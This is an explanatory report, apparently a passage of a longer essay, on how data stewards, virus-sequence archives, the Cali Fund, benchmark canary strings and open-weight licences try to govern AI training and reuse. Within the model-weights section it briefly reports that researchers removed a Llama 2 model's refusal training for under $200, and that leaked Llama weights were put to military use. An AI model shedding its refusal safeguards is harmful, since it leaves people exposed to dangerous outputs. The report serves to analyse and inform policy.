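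Pleias, a small French company, relied heavily on old books and newspapers whose copyright has expired for Common Corpus, and had to correct many scanning errors in them. Pleias also trained Baguettotron, a model with only 321 million parameters, on artificial exercises based on about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The summary of Baguettotron's training data has the highest grades for both transparency and usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's list, and the summaries for Apertus are close behind.

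A model trained on openly licensed data still answers without crediting its sources. But EleutherAI could publish the whole training dataset with its sources and licences, so Wikipedia's editors at least get credit there.

These developers gave up more than any large laboratory did, and no law required them to use only open licences. But they were universities, a nonprofit and a company founded to train on open data, and they already shared the stewards' aims. Their work shows that the rules are practical, but it gives much less evidence about whether the rules changed anyone's mind. Similarly, StarCoder2's developers accepted Software Heritage's conditions because they had already planned an open model.

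None of these models comes close to the leading systems of late 2026, but their developers also had far less money and computing power, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the rules weaken a model. Apertus's 8 percent figure is more informative. A large laboratory could probably remove sites that refuse AI use from its older data without much harm to a general-purpose model, though it might want to buy licences from medical publishers.

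### Company money and company engineers

Funding from AI companies may also influence the organizations that set these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023 to Common Crawl, which had received nearly all its money from one family's foundation for the previous 15 years. The Open Source Initiative's sponsors have included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, although it also received a Sloan Foundation grant for its work on defining open-source AI. Microsoft and Anthropic helped sponsor Creative Commons' 2023 global summit. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers, by contrast, pay for a service.

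The timing mostly suggests that this money did not shape the stewards' positions, though critics could see them as a return on it. Common Crawl gave its archive to everyone long before OpenAI existed. Creative Commons defended fair use in the dispute over IBM's Flickr dataset in 2019, when no chatbot company had any reason to seek its support. After the donations, however, Common Crawl refused to require users of its archive to give credit, a rule that would have exposed its donors' use of the data. Its director's practical objection to such a rule is plausible on its own.

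The suspicion that donors influence the rules is harder to dismiss at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose definition of open-source AI lets developers keep their training data private, which suits sponsors with secret data. But the definition also excludes Meta's Llama models, and the OSI criticised Meta by name while Meta was funding it. Donations may have more effect on which disputes a foundation avoids, but outsiders can seldom observe this.

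Company engineers have a more visible role in web standards. Three of the four people who wrote the 2022 version of robots.txt worked for Google, and a Google employee is co-writing the IETF's document on attaching preferences to web pages. The vocabulary's editors are Keller, who works for a think tank, and Thomson, who works for Mozilla, which gets most of its income from Google's payments for search traffic. Under their December 2025 draft, anyone who receives a preference "MAY choose to respect" it, where "MAY" is the IETF's formal term for something optional.

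That wording is weak evidence of industry influence, because Koster's original robots.txt, which he wrote for webmasters, was just as voluntary. A recent change to the vocabulary also points against industry influence. In September 2026 the editors added a category for AI answers, which publishers had wanted and earlier drafts had dropped.

Companies have more control over what a website can refuse today, because each decides what its crawlers' names cover. OpenAI decided on its own that robots.txt might not apply to ChatGPT-User. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that blocking Google-Extended did not at first keep a site's pages from being used to train the AI that writes answers in Google's search results.

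## Lessons for genetic data, AI benchmarks and other shared resources

People have no vote on how the AI companies that fetch their pages apply robots.txt. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how people who depend on a shared resource write and follow their own rules for it. Her work helps explain why some of the foundations' rules have worked better than others, and suggests what to expect from similar rules elsewhere.

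### Ostrom's eight principles

In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best spots to set their nets. Ostrom describes their solution in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Each September they listed every licensed fisher and every usable spot, then drew lots for the spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. They didn't need to pay a guard, because a fisher who arrived for a turn at a good spot would notice anyone who had taken it.

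Ostrom compared commons that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found these principles well supported. But the evidence came from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, where whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else.

Copying a digital work, such as Wikipedia's honey bee article, to train a model leaves the original intact. But the servers can run out of capacity, and volunteers can run out of time or lose interest if nobody visits. Khattar and Kostakis give the example of OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet relies on. The millions of copies in use did the project no harm, but it had far too few maintainers and was receiving roughly $2,000 a year in donations when a serious bug, Heartbleed, was discovered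 in 2014.

The table compares the foundations' instruments with Ostrom's principles.

| Principle | Where the foundations meet it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mozilla's Data Collective requires an account | Public pages and free download files are open to everyone, by design |
| Rules that fit local conditions | arXiv's request limit protects its own servers | Creative Commons licences use the same text for a poem and a huge photo archive |
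| A say for the people affected | Wikipedia's editors write most of its editorial policy | The editors do not approve contracts with AI companies |
| Monitoring | Server logs; Software Heritage's file identifiers | Outsiders cannot inspect most training sets |
| Graduated sanctions, mild at first | Slower access, then a block | A developer who already has the files loses little |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The Free Software Foundation's private first email | Disputes over training spend years in court |
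| Recognition by the state | Courts enforce the GPL, and EU law gives force to opt-outs | US copyright law may override a steward's contract |
| Nested bodies, with small groups inside larger ones | Each site writes its own robots.txt under an IETF standard | No larger body handles complaints that affect many sites |

Monitoring is the most serious gap. In Alanya, cheating was easy to notice because the cheat took a fishing spot that somebody else was about to use. A developer who uses a work against its author's wishes leaves the work in place, so the author may never find out. Server load is an exception because engineers can see it in their logs and act immediately, which is probably why the foundations' most dependable rules are the ones that protect servers.

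Rules on how developers use their copies have worked mainly when the developers still needed something from the steward or when the law backed the rule. If the same is true of other shared resources, an archive that regularly adds new data should be able to enforce conditions, but a steward that has already handed over a complete copy should find it much harder unless breaches happen in public.

### Two archives for virus sequences

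A genetic sequence is the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA or RNA, which laboratories can read and store as text. GenBank, run by the US government, has collected sequences since 1982 and exchanges them with partner archives in Europe and Japan. Anyone can download them without giving their name, and GenBank adds no conditions of its own.

Some scientists and governments did not want to share influenza data on those terms. Researchers worried that others would use their sequences to publish first, and poorer countries wanted to be sure of getting vaccines developed from their samples. GISAID, a nonprofit based in Germany, opened a database for both groups in 2008. Its *Database Access Agreement* describes 18 months of consultation on the database's terms with governments, flu researchers and companies that develop treatments.

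The agreement binds every user, since users must identify themselves and accept its terms to get a password. The influenza version (GISAID, 2011) requires users to credit the laboratories behind each sequence and make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory that collected the sample. Users can share the data only with other registered users. GISAID also tells them not to include any part of a sequence in a patent application.

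These duties cover downloading, publication and redistribution, but the 2011 agreement has no clause on AI models. A developer could train a model on flu sequences and publish the results with credit, but releasing a model that could repeat the sequences would arguably pass the data to outsiders.

GISAID can detect some breaches because each download belongs to a named account. According to GISAID's help page, its systems may suspend an account for 72 hours if a scraper slows the database for other users. If data turns up elsewhere, GISAID suspends the account linked to it and asks the user to correct the problem. The agreement is harsher, since any breach automatically ends a user's rights.

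The foundations' experience suggests that such an agreement should work well. Software Heritage's conditions on training became much less effective once developers could get a similar dataset elsewhere. By contrast, GISAID's ban on redistribution helps it remain the only source for much of its data, and flu researchers need new sequences every season.

The record mostly fits this prediction. GISAID says that countries share, on average, about 90 percent of their sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19 only through GISAID. This figure is self-reported, and it counts Malta as much as the United States, which has also put millions of sequences in GenBank. Even so, many laboratories clearly preferred an archive with conditions.

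GISAID's control over its data has drawbacks for science. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter calling for coronavirus sequences to go into fully open archives, where researchers could combine and republish them freely. In March 2023, GISAID suspended a group of scientists who had analysed sequences uploaded by Chinese researchers. The sequences came from samples taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. GISAID said the group had broken its terms, which the group denied.

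GISAID does poorly on two of Ostrom's principles, that the people affected by rules should have a say in changing them and that disputes should have a low-cost way to be resolved. It consulted widely before it opened, but it can now change its user agreement by giving notice, and anyone who keeps using the data is taken to accept the change. A user who disputes a decision must go to international arbitration in Germany, which few university researchers could afford.

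GenBank sets no conditions on the use of its data. Much like the Protein Data Bank, it therefore gives scientists more freedom but leaves its operators nothing to bargain with.

### The Cali Fund

Many of the species behind these sequences live in poorer countries, which receive little of the money that companies make from the data. In November 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, the countries in the UN's biodiversity treaty set up a fund to share some of that money. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) lists the sectors that should pay into it, including drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology and AI services related to sequence data.

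A company in one of these sectors that uses sequence data, directly or indirectly, should contribute if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. At that rate, a drug company with $2 billion in profit and $10 billion in revenue would contribute $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. Universities and public databases are exempt. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national circumstances and law allow.

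Because the decision uses the word "should", it binds no company. It also applies only once a company earns money, rather than when somebody downloads a sequence or trains a model. Outsiders would struggle to identify the companies that ought to pay, since GenBank does not record who uses its data. There is no penalty for ignoring the fund, though a company that pays gets a certificate that it has shared its benefits for the year.

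Voluntary payment has worked poorly for the foundations. Creative Commons gave up on voluntary signals and planned a contract instead, and Wikimedia Enterprise earns its money by selling a service.

The Cali Fund has done even worse than this record would suggest. Its designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, after 20 months of operation, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix, a British firm, gave $5,000, Belgium's E-BIOM $1,085 and Britain's TierraViva AI $1,000.

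The design gives companies reasons to wait. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so". Companies also worry about paying twice, because a country might refuse to recognise the fund's certificate and demand its own payment. In April 2026, the fund's steering committee was still working out what a certificate should mean. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Minutes of the meeting* (2026) list only three officers and an assistant representing its secretariat, and describe the volume of outside requests as unsustainable.

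Drug makers object to the principle of the fund as well as its details. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the industry's international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use sequence data to find medicines.

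Governments discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*, the president of the meeting asked ministers whether a company should pay on its total revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use sequence data. If such products brought in $500 million of the drug company's $10 billion, its payment at 0.1 percent would fall from $10 million to $500,000.

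The president's draft decision, also called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and left that question to a new working group. It supported temporary certificates and allowed early payouts once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. They will next meet in Quito in 2028.

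Landry cautions that the small sum does not yet prove the fund a failure. She has a point, since governments, unlike foundations, can make companies pay. The 2024 decision invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives, but a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had legislation to encourage contributions or was discussing any. Campaigners also want more than money. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance demanded "a real voice" for Indigenous peoples and the countries that supply genetic resources.

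### Test questions with a marker

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. But researchers like to publish their questions so that others can check the results, and crawlers then collect the questions along with other online content.

The files of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks by some 450 researchers, include a marker meant to prevent this, usually called a canary string. It consists of a request that developers keep the files out of training data, followed by a code of 32 random-looking characters. A developer can search its training text for the code and delete every document that contains it.

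Outsiders can also use the marker as a rough test by giving a model the first part of the code and asking for the rest. Each character has 16 possible values, so a model that wasn't trained on the code would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing just the last eight characters. If the model succeeds, it was almost certainly trained on a document containing the marker.

But the document might have been a blog post about the marker that contained no test questions. The opposite error is probably more common. When somebody copies a question to a homework site without the marker, the filter misses it, just as a preference in a photograph's header disappears when somebody reposts the picture.

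The marker is not binding. It applies when a developer filters data before training, and a developer who ignores it risks only embarrassment and a score that people no longer trust. Still, the foundations' experience suggests that large laboratories would comply fairly well, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt. A benchmark is also tiny, and its questions are more useful to an honest developer as a test than as training text. The most likely problem would be copies that accidentally get through the filtering.

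OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had inadvertently mixed parts of BIG-bench into the training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, reported that an early version of GPT-4 could recite the benchmark's canary code, as could Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether training on benchmark questions had raised models' scores. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to generate the original questions tended to drop further. The leading models of the time showed little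 or no drop. The study can't show whether anyone trained on the test deliberately, but it detected the effects of a breach without access to any training data. Wikipedia's editors have no comparable way to detect breaches.

Many test makers now keep their questions private or lock the files with a password so that ordinary crawlers can't read them. This makes the results harder for others to check, and somebody still has to run the test. Epoch AI, which made the mathematics test FrontierMath, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding some back as a check. A written contract would have been stronger than a verbal agreement, but the held-back problems were more useful because they could reveal a breach.

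### Model weights after download

Like a photographer on Flickr, an AI company that publishes a model's weights gives strangers a complete copy with terms attached. Meta's Llama licences, for example, came with a list of banned uses, including military ones.

Such terms bind people who accept them when they download the model. They may not bind someone who gets a copy from a friend, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. The terms mainly govern running the model, which people can do on a private computer with no connection to the company. The company can end the licence of a user it catches breaking the terms, but it cannot take back the file.

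Judging by the foundations' experience, the company will probably learn of a breach only when the user publishes something. Linux's developers, for example, could find their code in a router because the maker sold it to the public. The best-known cases fit this pattern closely.

In February 2023 Meta released the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the model, but the copies kept spreading. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model and described it in academic papers, which is how Reuters found out. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

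Credit is somewhat easier to enforce. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could describe pictures. Developers in Beijing noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters on a set of bamboo strips. They had trained their own model, MiniCPM, to do this using scans they had never published. Llama3-V also made similar mistakes to MiniCPM. The Stanford students apologised, and the team withdrew the model within days. Public embarrassment worked as it had for the GPL, but only because the copy was public and the team members cared about their reputations.

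Developers can also try to build a restriction into the model. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers at Palisade Research removed this training from a Llama 2 model in 2023 for less than $200. The nonprofit Arc Institute went further with Evo 2, a DNA model whose weights it released in 2025, by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. This is harder to get around than a licence term, though anyone with enough skill could download such genomes from GenBank and train the model further.

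The dependable alternative is to keep the weights on a server and let people use the model through it, as DeepMind first did with AlphaFold 3. The company can then monitor use and revoke access, but researchers lose much of what made open weights useful.

### How far the comparison goes

A sceptic could say that these resources have too little in common for lessons from one to apply to another. Wikipedia's editors want people to reuse their work, while benchmark creators want developers to keep their tests out of training data. Governments created the Cali Fund by agreement under a treaty, so it is hardly private ordering. Ostrom's cases were also small, each with 50 to 15,000 people sharing a resource in a single country. *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014), edited by Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, argues that shared knowledge needs its own framework, partly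 because somebody has to create it before anyone can share it.

People share these resources for different reasons, so a good rule for one may be a bad rule for another. But an owner's reason for sharing a file doesn't affect whether anyone can see what happens to the copies. A flu sequence, a test question and a set of model weights are equally easy to copy onto a private computer.

GISAID's conditions attracted contributors who would otherwise have kept their data to themselves. Those laboratories could still withhold their data, as can communities with the only recordings of a rare language. Wikipedia's editors published their text long ago, so GISAID's success is a poor guide to what they could demand.

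Creative Commons' chief executive, Tumadóttir, describes copyright as "a tool, not a governance framework". Ostrom's principles support this view. Copyright can provide penalties and court enforcement, but it doesn't provide monitoring or give contributors a say in the rules. It does even less for genetic data, benchmarks and model weights, because a natural DNA sequence is a fact, many benchmarks have licences that already allow copying, and the copyright status of weights is uncertain.

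Tumadóttir also asks when norms are enough and when stewards need conditions they can enforce. Norms seem to work adequately when they are easy to follow and the developer benefits too, as with deleting a test file. They have failed almost completely when following them would require a company to pay millions of dollars that its competitors are not paying. But enforceable conditions also give power to whoever enforces them. The agreement that led laboratories to share their sequences also allows GISAID to suspend a researcher without notice.
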